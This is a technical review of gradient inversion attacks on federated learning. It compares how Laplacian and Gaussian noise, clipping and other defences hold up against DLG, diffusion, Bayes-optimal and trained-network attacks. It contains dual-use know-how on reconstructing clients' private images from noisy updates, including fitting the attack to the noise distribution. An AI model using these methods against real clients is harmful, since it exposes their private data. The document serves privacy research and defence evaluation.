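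*Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that noise larger than the bias gradient is guaranteed to defeat reconstruction attacks such as DLG. This is convincing for attacks that divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient, but too strong as a general rule. The weight gradient of every neuron is the same image multiplied by a different number, so an attacker can ignore the bias gradient and look for the pattern that all the neurons share.

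### Noise longer than the gradient

An attack can succeed even when the noise has a much larger L2 norm than the gradient. For example, a fully connected layer with 1,000 neurons that takes a 32 by 32 colour photo (3,072 values) as input has a weight gradient with about 3.07 million entries. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 photo with an L2 norm of 27.24. With ‖δ‖ = 0.1, that photo's gradient has an L2 norm of 0.1 × 27.24, or about 2.7.

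Noise with a variance of 0.0001 has a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. Over 3.07 million entries, the noise vector has a length of about 0.01 × √3,070,000, or 17.5, which is more than six times the length of the gradient. Yet the reconstructed photo has an MSE of only 0.01 and is easy to recognise.

This works because the attacker estimates 3,072 pixel values from 3.07 million gradient entries. The noise spreads over millions of directions, but a change in the photo can move the gradient in only 3,072 of them, and least squares discards the noise in the rest. The remaining noise has a length of about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55, which is a fifth of the gradient's length. Comparing the length of the full noise with that of the gradient therefore makes the defence look much stronger than it is. Extra neurons help the attacker only if they add to ‖δ‖, since a neuron with a zero error signal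 contributes only noise.

### How clipping changes the pixel error

Clipping alone barely hinders an attacker, because it multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (2024) found that clipping does not change the bound on the reconstruction error when the gradient has no noise, but increases the error that noise causes.

Clipping the gradient in the example from 2.7 to 1 also divides the error signals by 2.7, which multiplies the MSE by about 7.4. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the MSE rises from 0.01 to 0.074.

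More generally, the length of this layer's weight gradient is ‖δ‖ times the L2 norm of the image. If clipping keeps it below C, the MSE is at least

noise variance × ‖x‖² / C².

A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as one of 32 by 32. At the same average brightness and contrast, its squared norm is 49 times larger, and so is this minimum. For a given clipping limit and noise level, small images are the most exposed to reconstruction.

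An attacker who wants the original brightness has to undo the clipping without knowing the factor. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* considers a model whose gradient is the photo itself. Since pixels lie between 0 and 1, the norm of a 32 by 32 colour photo can't exceed 55.43, so the attacker can try factors from 1 to 55.43 and keep the best-looking result. But undoing the clipping also multiplies the noise. In the paper's example, scaling the photo back up by 27.24 raises the standard deviation of the noise from 0.033 to 0.91.

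*Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors* (Ziller, Riess and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar model, in which the client clips to an L2 norm C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation Cσ. If the attacker doesn't rescale, the expected MSE is at least C²σ². This minimum can be misleading. It is 0.0001 both for C = 1 with σ = 0.01 and for C = 0.01 with σ = 1, but for 1,000 pixels the correlation between the reconstruction and the original can reach 95.3% in the first case and only 3.2% in the second. In the second case, the client sends an almost black image, so even a small amount of noise hides its content. The true MSE is then much higher than the minimum because the reconstruction is too dark.

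### Uneven protection

The same noise protects some images much better than others. The MSE depends on ‖δ‖, and an image that the model gets badly wrong usually has larger error signals, so it leaks more. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) found that the clearest reconstructions from noisy gradients came from neurons with large gradients. Clipping does not even this out, because it limits the norm of the whole gradient, which can stay under the limit when one neuron has a large gradient and the rest have small ones.

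Larger batches make reconstruction less accurate if the noise stays the same. Averaging over eight images divides each image's error signals by eight, which raises the MSE at least 64-fold. With ‖δ‖ = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.0001, the MSE rises from 0.01 to at least 0.64. A client loses this advantage if it clips each image's gradient separately and reduces the noise in proportion to the batch size, as the ε formula allows.

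Error signals shrink as a model improves, so noise of a constant scale protects images least in the first rounds and disturbs training most in the last ones. In *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning*, Wei and Liu (2021) report that training with a fixed clipping limit and noise level can leave images recoverable despite its formal guarantee. They propose adding more noise early in training and less later.

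For networks with convolutional layers, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, derived a more general formula. It uses the Jacobian J, a table that lists how much each gradient entry changes when each pixel changes. The expected squared error, summed over all pixels, is approximately

noise variance × (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … ),

where the λ values are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. There is one for each of a set of basic patterns that together make up any image, and it measures how strongly that pattern affects the gradient. For a fully connected layer with known error signals, every λ equals ‖δ‖², which gives the simpler formula again.

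In LeNet, the largest eigenvalues were 1 or more, while a few were around 0.01. The same noise therefore causes at least 100 times as much squared error in the weakest patterns as in the strongest. Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested this with equal-sized perturbations in different directions. The measured MSE was very close to the predicted 1/λ on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 the prediction was only a lower bound.

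They also added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 to the gradients of a well-trained network. Protection seemed reasonable judging by the average MSE, but many individual digits, and some whole classes, were far easier to recover than average. The same noise also protected images much less with the large starting weights of the DLG code than with the two standard initialization methods they tried.

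The general formula assumes that the noise is small and that the attacker always finds the best match to the gradient. Real searches often get stuck and do worse. But an attacker who knows what photos usually look like can fill in the weak patterns that the noise has hidden, which the formula doesn't account for.

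## What experiments with Laplacian noise found

Strong enough Laplacian noise stops reconstruction attacks, but the amount needed depends on the attack, and in most experiments the noise reduced the model's accuracy. To prevent reconstruction, Zhu and colleagues had to add so much noise that a classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 46%. Five years later, Meng and colleagues recovered a recognisable face from a gradient with the same nominal amount of noise. Many other researchers tested only Gaussian noise, but their results are still useful because most direct comparisons found little difference between the two types at the same variance.

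### The 2019 test

Zhu and colleagues added Laplacian or Gaussian noise to gradients at four levels, ran the DLG attack on the noisy gradients, and judged by eye whether the reconstructed images were still recognisable. They also measured the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 classifier at each level. Two of the three conference reviewers had asked how much the defences would reduce accuracy.

| Noise level | Accuracy with Laplacian noise (%) | Accuracy with Gaussian noise (%) | Did the noise stop DLG? |
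|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 76.3 | – |
| 0.0001 | 75.6 | 75.6 | No |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 73.3 | No |
| 0.01 | 46.2 | 45.3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | at most 1 | at most 1 | Yes |

Guessing among 100 classes gives an accuracy of 1%, so the classifier did no better than guessing at the highest noise level. At a noise level of 0.001, the reconstructions had visible flaws but were still recognisable. A usable level might exist between 0.001 and 0.01, but the experiments didn't include one in that range.

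The two halves of the table probably describe different networks. Zhu and colleagues attacked untrained networks, whereas the accuracy figures must come from trained ones. The 76.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 is also far higher than a small LeNet-type network, like the one in the published DLG code, normally reaches. The table therefore doesn't show that noise of 0.01 was necessary or sufficient to protect the classifier whose accuracy fell by 30 points.

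The amount of noise at each level is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues call 0.01 a "scale" in their introduction and a "variance" in most of their description of the experiment. If 0.01 is the scale, the variance was 0.0002, a fiftieth of 0.01.

Judging by the accuracy figures, the Laplacian and Gaussian noise probably had the same variance. Common software takes the standard deviation as the scale of Gaussian noise, so if the researchers had entered 0.01 as the scale for both types, the Laplacian noise would have had twice the variance. Accuracy falls so steeply around this level that the extra noise should have lowered accuracy by several points, yet the classifier with Laplacian noise did slightly better. The 0.01 could still be either the shared variance or the standard deviation. Meng and colleagues used the same four numbers as variances.

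Zhu and colleagues preferred another defence, pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. Their reconstructions became unrecognisable once they pruned more than about 20% of the entries, and earlier research had shown that training can tolerate much more pruning. Huang and colleagues warned that such thresholds come from weak attacks and may not hold against stronger ones. The same caution applies to the noise levels in the table.

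### Faces and a diffusion model

Meng and colleagues tested the four levels on faces of 256 by 256 pixels from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They compared DLG with an attack of their own that uses a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. Their attack works like this:

1. The attacker takes a pretrained diffusion model and a public reference photo, and generates an image from them.
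2. The attacker runs the image through the client's network and computes its gradient.
3. The attacker adjusts the diffusion model's own weights to reduce the cosine distance between this gradient and the client's.
4. The attacker repeats this up to 200 times, and starts again with a fresh copy of the diffusion model for the next gradient.

DLG can put any value in any pixel. The diffusion model starts out producing smooth, realistic images, so its search tends strongly towards faces. The table gives the results for Laplacian noise.

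| Noise variance | DLG: MSE | DLG: PSNR (decibels) | Diffusion attack: MSE | Diffusion attack: PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 13.2 | 0.003 | 25.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.151 | 8.2 | 0.008 | 21.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.196 | 7.1 | 0.018 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.218 | 6.6 | 0.069 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.221 | 6.5 | 0.115 | 9.4 |

DLG failed at every noise level. Even at the lowest, its PSNR was about the same as an unrelated photo's. Zhu and colleagues had recognised their reconstructions at noise levels of 0.0001 and 0.001, but they had also found that DLG worked only on images up to 64 by 64 pixels. On these larger faces, it did poorly even without noise. Testing the defence only with DLG on large photos would therefore make almost any amount of noise look sufficient.

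The diffusion attack remained accurate at noise variances of 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.01 it produced the smiling man with glasses mentioned earlier. Its score fell to the level of guessing only at 0.1. From 0.0001 to 0.1 the variance rises a thousandfold, but the attack's MSE rises only about fifteenfold. In the simple formula for a fully connected layer, the MSE rises in proportion to the variance. The attack's MSE probably rises more slowly because the diffusion model tends to produce a face however noisy the gradient is, and one face is never extremely far from another in pixel values.

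With noisy gradients, the diffusion attack's image first approached the original and then got worse, as the search began to reproduce the noise. Meng and colleagues scored the image with the lowest MSE, which a real attacker couldn't identify without the original. But an attacker could look through the sequence of images and pick the cleanest face, so this scoring probably exaggerates the leak only a little.

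The results may also come from a single face. Every PSNR in the table matches the value computed from the MSE beside it, whereas a PSNR averaged over several faces would normally be higher. The researchers may instead have computed the PSNR from an average MSE.

Their SSIM scores never fall below 0.985, even where DLG fails completely, probably because the SSIM formula was used with constants meant for a different pixel range. The LPIPS scores are no more helpful. DLG's failed reconstructions score between 0.001 and 0.002, where 0 means identical images, whereas Yue and colleagues measured 0.63 between two different photos of the same class.

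### Noise on a FedAvg update

The tests so far used the gradient of a single image. Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, attacked FedAvg updates instead. Each client held 50 images from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and trained on them ten times in batches of five, for a total of 100 steps.

The attack by Dimitrov and colleagues simulates the client's training steps. It uses a separate set of dummy images for each of the ten passes over the data, then matches up the ten versions of each image and averages them. The attacker knew how many images of each class the client had. The researchers chose noise levels that would lower the model's accuracy by about one and four percentage points, and measured accuracy after 250 rounds with ten clients in each.

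| Noise | Variance | Accuracy (%) | Images recovered (%) | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70.1 | 65.5 | 21.5 |
| Gaussian, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 68.9 | 48.0 | 20.2 |
| Laplacian, 0.01 | 0.0002 | 68.9 | 38.9 | 19.4 |
| Laplacian, 0.02 | 0.0008 | 65.9 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| Gaussian, 0.03 | 0.0009 | 66.1 | 17.2 | 16.8 |

Dimitrov and colleagues write σ for both types of noise. The variances in the table assume that σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and the scale b of the Laplacian noise. The results support this assumption, because under it the share of recovered images falls steadily as the variance rises. If σ were the standard deviation for both, Laplacian and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 would have the same variance, yet 39% of the images were recovered with Laplacian noise and 48% with Gaussian noise.

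Laplacian noise with a scale of 0.01 lowered accuracy by about one point and cut the share of recovered images by two fifths. Doubling the scale lowered accuracy by another three points and halved the remaining share, but the attack still recovered almost one image in five. Recovery also fell as training progressed without noise. By the eleventh round, the attack recovered 38.4% of the images, about as many as in the first round with a scale of 0.01.

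Noise weakened a simpler attack, which uses the same dummy images for all ten passes, much more. Without noise, it recovered 59.9% of images, nearly as many as the better attack. With Laplacian noise, it recovered 14.9% at a scale of 0.01 and 3.7% at 0.02. The better attack probably withstands noise because averaging ten versions of an image cancels some of the errors. Testing only the simpler attack would have suggested that noise gives almost complete protection for a loss of four points of accuracy.

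Dimitrov and colleagues also tried setting randomly chosen gradient entries to zero, and found that noise gave a better trade-off between accuracy and protection. Zeroing entries with a probability of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 66.6%, close to the accuracy with the stronger noise, but the attack recovered 27.6% of the images. Zhu and colleagues, who removed the smallest entries and used a much weaker attack, got a different result.

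### Laplacian and Gaussian noise compared

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the variance of the noise matters much more than its type, although they found Laplacian noise slightly more protective at a variance of 0.001. Meng and colleagues reached the same conclusion. At a variance of 0.01, the diffusion attack's MSE was 0.069 with Laplacian noise and 0.068 with Gaussian noise. At 0.1 the gap was larger, 0.115 against 0.080, but the comparison may use only one face, so it is weak evidence that Laplacian noise protects better.

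*Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* tested Laplacian noise in place of Gaussian noise at five scales from 0.0001 to 0.5. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two kinds of noise gave almost identical reconstruction errors at the same scale. Laplacian noise has twice the variance of Gaussian noise at the same scale, but a factor of two is hard to see in a test whose scales span a factor of 5,000.

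These results fit the formula for a fully connected layer, in which only the variance of the noise matters.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021), however, left Laplacian noise out of their tests in *PRECODE* because earlier research had found that it protected less than Gaussian noise and reduced accuracy more. A difference in the amount of noise can't easily explain both findings, because more noise should reduce accuracy but improve protection. The type of noise may therefore matter in some setups, but the larger differences in the other comparisons came from the variance and the attack.

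For large networks, the smaller ε is still a good reason to prefer Gaussian noise, even if the reconstructions look much the same.

### SSIM with Gaussian noise

Most experiments with usable SSIM scores added Gaussian noise, but their results are a reasonable guide to Laplacian noise of the same variance. The clearest results are in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), where clients fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The attacker used a pretrained generator to reconstruct single CIFAR-10 images. In a stronger version of the attack, the server also added trainable weights to every layer to encode each image patch's position, so the clients' gradients revealed more about the image's layout.

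| Defence | SSIM, basic attack | SSIM, attack with position weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Clipping to a norm of 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Clipping alone did almost nothing to prevent reconstruction, as the theory predicts. Noise with a variance of 0.0001 removed most of the stronger attack's advantage, and a variance of 0.01 left nothing recognisable. The average was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so some images were probably reconstructed much better than others.

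Wang, Pan and Yao (2026), in *FedFG*, found far weaker protection. They attacked a small LeNet-5 network with DLG and the method of Geiping and colleagues, adding a smoothness penalty to both. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.001, the reconstructions were still highly recognisable. With a variance of 0.1, most reconstructions of handwritten digits and greyscale photos of clothing had a PSNR of 15 to 21 decibels and an SSIM above 0.5, and faint outlines were visible. That variance is ten times the one that reduced SSIM to 0.03 in the transformer test.

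A likely reason is that the gradients differed in size. By the formula for a fully connected layer, a PSNR of 18 decibels at a noise variance of 0.1 requires error signals with a length of about 2.5, 25 times the length in the worked example. A badly fitting small network can have gradients that large. The smoothness penalty would also remove some of the speckle that noise leaves, especially on plain backgrounds. Wang, Pan and Yao showed only a few example images, and they had a reason to look for cases where noise fails because they were promoting a rival defence. Even so, their result suggests that a noise level that protects one network may not protect another.

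An SSIM score also has to be compared with a baseline. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, the attacker started from a prior image that already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the private one. The researchers added random noise to the updates of their most exposed client in round 90. At σ = 0.01, SSIM fell to about 0.37, so the update no longer helped the attacker. They proposed treating any score at or below this baseline as safe. In the transformer test, the average score was lower, at 0.31, even though the attacker had partly recovered the images.

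Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which clips each image's gradient and then adds Gaussian noise. They attacked a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, starting from weights at which the attack was known to work. Without protection, SSIM rose close to 1 within 200 iterations. With DP-SGD at an ε of 8 and a clipping limit of 1.2, the reconstruction looked like random noise and SSIM stayed very low.

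The experiments also included PDP-SGD, which adds a penalty to the loss instead of noise to the gradient. The reconstruction was practically the same as without any protection, although the developers of PDP-SGD had presented it as a form of differential privacy. A client that wants protection from gradient matching has to disturb the gradient it sends.

### The cost in accuracy

Huang and colleagues wrote that a successful defence needs enough noise to reduce accuracy by more than 30% on CIFAR-10, and attributed this claim to Zhu and colleagues and Wei and colleagues. The number probably comes from the 2019 table, where accuracy dropped by 30 points with Laplacian noise and 31 with Gaussian noise. That table is for CIFAR-100, and it shows the accuracy lost at one coarse noise level in one training setup.

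Accuracy falls much less in other setups. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues trained three classifiers to tell photos of hot dogs from those of other food, a task where guessing would be right half the time, and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

| Network | No noise (%) | ε = 50 (%) | ε = 25 (%) | ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 58.4 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
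| Pretrained ResNet50, last layer only | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Pretrained DINOv2, last layer only | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.4 |

The small network barely learned the task in any version, so its results are weak evidence about the noise. The pretrained networks lost between 0.4 and 4.2 points, and the strongest of them lost the least. Training only the last layer helps because the client adds noise to a few thousand entries instead of millions, and the rest of the network stays unchanged.

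Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues measured accuracy on hot dog photos and protection on handwritten digits, using different networks. They didn't attack the ResNet50 or DINOv2 classifiers. Where clients train only the last layer, an attacker might fail to recover the photos even without noise, as happened with the Quick, Draw! sketches. The small losses in the table therefore don't show how much accuracy is lost by adding enough noise to stop the attack on the digits.

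The effect of noise on accuracy also depends on the number of clients. With ten clients of equal size, the averaged update has a tenth of the noise variance of a single client's update. The same noise should therefore reduce accuracy much more in a project with three hospitals than in one with thousands of phones.

The evidence that noise strong enough to protect images also lowers accuracy is strongest where researchers measured both effects in the same training setup. In Dimitrov and colleagues' experiments, noise lowered accuracy by four points, and the best attack still reconstructed 19% of the images. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, more noise also lowered both accuracy and the PSNR of the reconstructed images over a complete FedAvg run with unevenly distributed data.

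In the 2019 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, noise with a variance of 0.01 lowered the classifier's accuracy by 30 points, yet in 2024 Meng and colleagues could still make out a face at that level. The two experiments used different networks and images, so nobody has shown both failures in one system. Attacks have also improved. The diffusion attack in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) beat the best earlier method by about one decibel at a Gaussian variance of 0.01, and Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2026), in *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser*, report that theirs remains effective against added noise. Each improvement increases the noise a client needs, without reducing the accuracy lost at a given noise level.

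## Attacks that take the noise into account

Most of the attacks described so far treat the client's gradient as exact. If the gradient contains noise, the search fits the image to the noise too, which fills it with speckle. But the server's operator usually knows how the clients protect their gradients, since they all run the same training software, and can adapt the attack, which may then succeed against a defence that stopped the original version.

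*Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on three defences that don't add ordinary noise. One of them, Soteria, changes the gradient of a single layer, and its developers had shown that it withstood both DLG and the attack of Geiping and colleagues. Balunović and colleagues left that layer out when they compared gradients, and recovered images almost perfectly early in training. An attacker who doesn't know which layer was changed can try leaving out each in turn. A client that added Laplacian noise to only one layer would be vulnerable to the same attack.

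PRECODE, the defence by Scheliga and colleagues, inserts a random step near the end of the network. In a fully connected network, this doesn't change the ratio of weight to bias gradients in the first layer, so dividing one by the other, as before, returned the images exactly. The third defence, which distorts the images before training, failed in the first training steps even against the unchanged attack of Geiping and colleagues, but worked later in training.

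### The most probable image

Balunović and colleagues also derived the best possible attack on a noisy gradient, counting a guess as successful if it lies within a fixed distance of the private image. The best guess is the centre of the ball of that radius most likely to contain the private image, given the gradient. As the distance shrinks towards zero, the best guess becomes the most probable image given the gradient.

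Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, splits this probability into two parts. For a candidate image x and a received gradient g, the attacker should maximise

log p(g | x) + log p(x).

The first part, the likelihood, measures how probable the received gradient would be if x were the private image, and follows directly from the noise distribution. The second part, the image prior, measures how probable x is as an image before the attacker has seen any gradient. An attacker who maximises the sum is Bayes-optimal, meaning that in theory nobody can do better with the same information.

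Write g′ for the gradient that the candidate image would produce without noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

−(1 / 2σ²) × (sum over all entries of (gᵢ − g′ᵢ)²),

and for Laplacian noise of scale b it is

−(1 / b) × (sum over all entries of |gᵢ − g′ᵢ|).

The attacker should minimize the squared differences between gradients under Gaussian noise and the absolute differences under Laplacian noise. DLG is the best attack on Gaussian noise for an attacker with no prior knowledge of what images look like. The cosine distance used by Geiping and colleagues fits neither type of noise.

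The factors in front of the sums set the weight of the gradient relative to the prior. Doubling b halves that weight, so an attacker who knows that the noise is strong should rely more on what images usually look like.

Matching by absolute differences suits Laplacian noise because this noise produces very large values more often than Gaussian noise of the same variance. Suppose five neurons with equal error signals give the readings 0.74, 0.79, 0.81, 0.86 and 1.60 for a pixel whose true value is 0.8. Matching by squared differences returns the mean, 0.96, which the 1.60 reading pulls upwards, while matching by absolute differences returns the median, 0.81.

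### Testing the fitted attack

Nobody can write down the exact probability of a photo, so Balunović and colleagues used total variation as a stand-in for the prior and searched for the image with the Adam optimizer. They attacked single images on a small convolutional network, with either Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 or Laplacian noise of scale 0.1, which has a variance of 0.02, twice that of the Gaussian noise. To compare the attacks fairly, they tried 480 combinations of settings for each distance measure. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels over 100 images, for untrained networks.

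| Images and noise | Squared differences | Absolute differences | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Gaussian | 19.95 | 19.39 | 19.70 |
| Digits, Laplacian | 18.86 | 19.99 | 18.64 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 21.81 | 21.49 | 21.53 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplacian | 21.02 | 21.89 | 20.87 |

Squared differences worked best under Gaussian noise and absolute differences under Laplacian noise, as the theory predicts. This also held after 500 training steps, though every score was roughly 3 to 4 decibels lower. Under Laplacian noise, using absolute differences raised the score by about one decibel on the untrained networks.

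They also ran their own approximation of the Bayes-optimal attack, which should match the best column in each row. For plain noise it mostly came close but was up to 0.7 decibels worse. They write that it did best in every case except Gaussian noise, but in their own results absolute differences did better for plain Laplacian noise. The simpler attacks probably did better because they had an extra setting that gave some layers more weight than others.

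The Bayes-optimal approach helped much more when the client set a random half of the gradient entries to zero and then added Laplacian noise. An entry near zero may be one the client erased, so the attacker shouldn't treat it as strong evidence. On CIFAR-10, the attack that accounted for this reached 20.5 decibels, compared with 17.4 for the best of the others.

In a last test, Balunović and colleagues drew the private data, 20 numbers per record, from a normal distribution, so the prior was known exactly. They added Laplacian noise and compared four attackers, each assuming either the right or the wrong distribution for the data and for the noise. The attacker who assumed both correctly came clearly closest to the private record.

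### Half the error at the same variance

The gain from using absolute differences can be calculated for the simple case of a fully connected layer with known error signals. With Laplacian noise of scale b, the earlier least-squares estimate has an expected squared error of 2b² / ‖δ‖² per pixel.

If n neurons all have the same error signal δ, dividing each gradient entry by δ gives n readings of the pixel, each with Laplacian noise of scale b/δ.

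1. Least squares returns the mean of the readings. Its variance is the variance of one reading divided by n, which is 2(b/δ)² / n.
2. Absolute differences return the median. For large n, the variance of a median is about 1 / (4n f(0)²), where f(0) is the height of the noise density at its peak.
3. The peak of a Laplace density of scale b/δ has the height δ / 2b, so the variance of the median is about (b/δ)² / n.

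Because nδ² is the same as ‖δ‖², the error of the median is

MSE = b² / ‖δ‖²,

which is half the error of least squares. Gaussian noise with the same variance gives 2b² / ‖δ‖², and there no other way of combining the readings improves on least squares unless the attacker also uses a prior. A fitted attacker's error variance under Laplacian noise is therefore about half that under Gaussian noise of equal variance. With a noise variance of 0.0001 and ‖δ‖ = 0.1, the MSE is 0.005 instead of 0.01, or 23 decibels instead of 20.

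The median is more accurate than the mean because the Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, which puts many readings very close to the true value. If the neurons have different error signals, the attacker takes a weighted median, and the advantage is the same unless a few neurons dominate. The advantage almost disappears when there are only a few readings. For three neurons with equal error signals, the median's variance is 4% below the mean's.

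The halving leads to the same rule of thumb as the ε calculation, that Laplacian noise of scale b protects about as well as Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of b. In the table above, where b and the standard deviation were both 0.1, the fitted attacks scored almost the same against both kinds of noise, with 19.99 and 19.95 decibels on digits and 21.89 and 21.81 on CIFAR-10. Using squared differences against the Laplacian noise should have lowered the attacker's score by 3 decibels, but it fell by about one, presumably because the smoothness penalty had already removed some of the speckle.

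The comparisons in the previous section could easily miss this weakness. Zhu and colleagues matched gradients by squared differences and Meng and colleagues by cosine distance, so neither attack exploited the shape of Laplacian noise.

### Training a network on noisy gradients

An attacker can also adapt without writing down any formula for the noise. In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to turn noisy gradients back into images. The server's operator would do this as follows:

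1. Collect public images similar to the clients'.
2. Compute the gradient of each image with the current weights of the shared model.
3. Add the same kind and amount of noise that the clients add.
4. Train a network to predict each image from its noisy gradient.
5. Feed a client's gradient into the trained network.

The researchers used the 50,000 training photos of CIFAR-10 as public images and tested the attack on 1,000 other photos. Training took about an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The client's model was a LeNet with 15,000 weights, and the noise was Gaussian with a variance of 0.01, which earlier researchers had considered sufficient. The table shows the MSE.

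| Attack | One image, no noise | One image, noise | Four images, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | 0.022 | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Search with an image generator | 0.001 | 0.124 | 0.157 |
| Trained network | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

Without noise, the generator-based search was the best attack. With noise, both searches had a larger error than a plain grey image would have if pixel values were evenly distributed. The trained network's error was about a tenth of theirs, equivalent to a PSNR of 19 decibels. Someone who tested only the two searches would have concluded that the noise prevented reconstruction.

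Part of the reason is that the network learns to minimise squared error over many examples. Its best possible output is the average of all the images that might have produced the noisy gradient, weighted by probability. This average tends to be blurry, but it has the lowest expected MSE of any guess. Minimising squared error is a slightly different goal from finding the single most probable image, and it suits evaluation by MSE particularly well.

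The attack doesn't need much public data. With 5,000 images it was nearly as accurate as with 50,000, and even 500 beat the older attacks on defended gradients. Public images of entirely different classes gave poor results on their own, but adding random images with the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as those photos lowered the MSE under noise to 0.029, far below the 0.124 of the generator-based search.

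The attack network learns to invert gradients from one set of weights, so the operator would probably have to retrain it, at least partly, for each round. The network also takes one input per gradient entry, which is manageable for LeNet but not for a model with millions of weights. For a ResNet with 270,000 weights, Wu and colleagues halved the input by grouping the entries at random and summing each group. The MSE under noise was then 0.021, compared with 0.133 for the pixel search. All the photos were 32 by 32 pixels, in batches of at most four.

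### Generative models as noise filters

A total variation penalty reduces speckle but also blurs textures and edges. A generative model trained on real photos is a much more precise prior because it can distinguish plausible texture from random speckle. Recent attacks use such models in different ways, and how well they handle noise depends on how closely they combine the model with the gradient.

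In *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, published in November 2025, the gradient steers a diffusion model while it generates an image. The attack starts from pure random noise and repeats these steps:

1. The diffusion model predicts the finished image from the current, still noisy one.
2. The attacker computes the gradient that the client's network would produce for this prediction, and measures its distance from the client's gradient.
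3. The image moves partly in a random direction, as in normal generation, and partly in the direction that reduces the distance.

The attack needs one pass through the model, which was trained on face photos, and doesn't change its weights, whereas the 2024 attack by Meng and colleagues retrained its diffusion model for every gradient. The researchers tested the attack on single face images of 256 by 256 pixels, with a small convolutional network as the client's model, and got these PSNRs.

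| Noise variance | Gaussian noise (decibels) | Laplacian noise (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| 0.0001 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| 0.001 | 24.1 | 24.2 |
| 0.01 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

At a Laplacian variance of 0.01, the 2024 attack reached 11.6 decibels. With Gaussian noise of the same variance, DLG reached 6.6 decibels, the pixel search of Geiping and colleagues reached 11.3, and two GAN-based attacks reached just under 14. At a variance of 0.1, the noise still makes the result no better than a guess.

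The researchers concluded that the type of noise has a negligible effect, but their attack uses Euclidean distance, a squared-difference measure that suits Gaussian noise. By the calculation above, using absolute differences would probably have given better images in the Laplacian column.

As in the 2024 study, the scores are for the image closest to the original, before the search began to fit the noise. An attacker can't identify that image directly, but knows roughly how far the true image's gradient should be from the received one, because the difference is the noise. For m weights, the expected squared distance is m × 2b². A search that gets clearly below this has started to fit the noise and should stop.

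The results also depend on the network and the batch size. Without noise, the same attack reached 45 decibels on fully connected networks but only about 11 on a ResNet-18, which is close to guessing. It also dropped from 41 decibels for a single image to 12 for a batch of eight. The table therefore describes a nearly ideal situation for the attacker.

Baglin and colleagues attacked FedAvg updates instead. Their prior is a flow-matching model, which learns the direction and distance to push each pixel to turn random noise into a realistic image. A realistic image needs only a small push, so the attack adds the size of the push to the cosine distance and total variation as a penalty on unrealistic images. It also compares gradients at a point between the client's weights before and after training, which suits a multi-step update better than the starting weights do.

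The flow model was trained on ImageNet, and the clients trained on CIFAR-10. Each client ran five batches. The table shows the effect of Gaussian noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Model accuracy (%) | SSIM of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 0.621 |
| 0.0001 | 68.4 | 0.618 |
| 0.001 | 59.8 | 0.469 |
| 0.002 | 10.0 | 0.306 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.070 |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing, so the noise made the model useless before it fully destroyed the reconstructions. Baglin and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.001 for their main comparison on the grounds that it left accuracy mostly intact, but in their own results accuracy fell by more than ten points.

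The flow model contributes only a little to the attack's success under noise. At a noise level of 0.001, the older attack that introduced the in-between weights reached an SSIM of 0.443 without a generative model, and the new attack reached 0.469. Without noise the gap was larger, 0.560 against 0.621. Two other attacks without a generative model fell to 0.09 or less, so comparing gradients at the right weights seems to have mattered more than the flow model.

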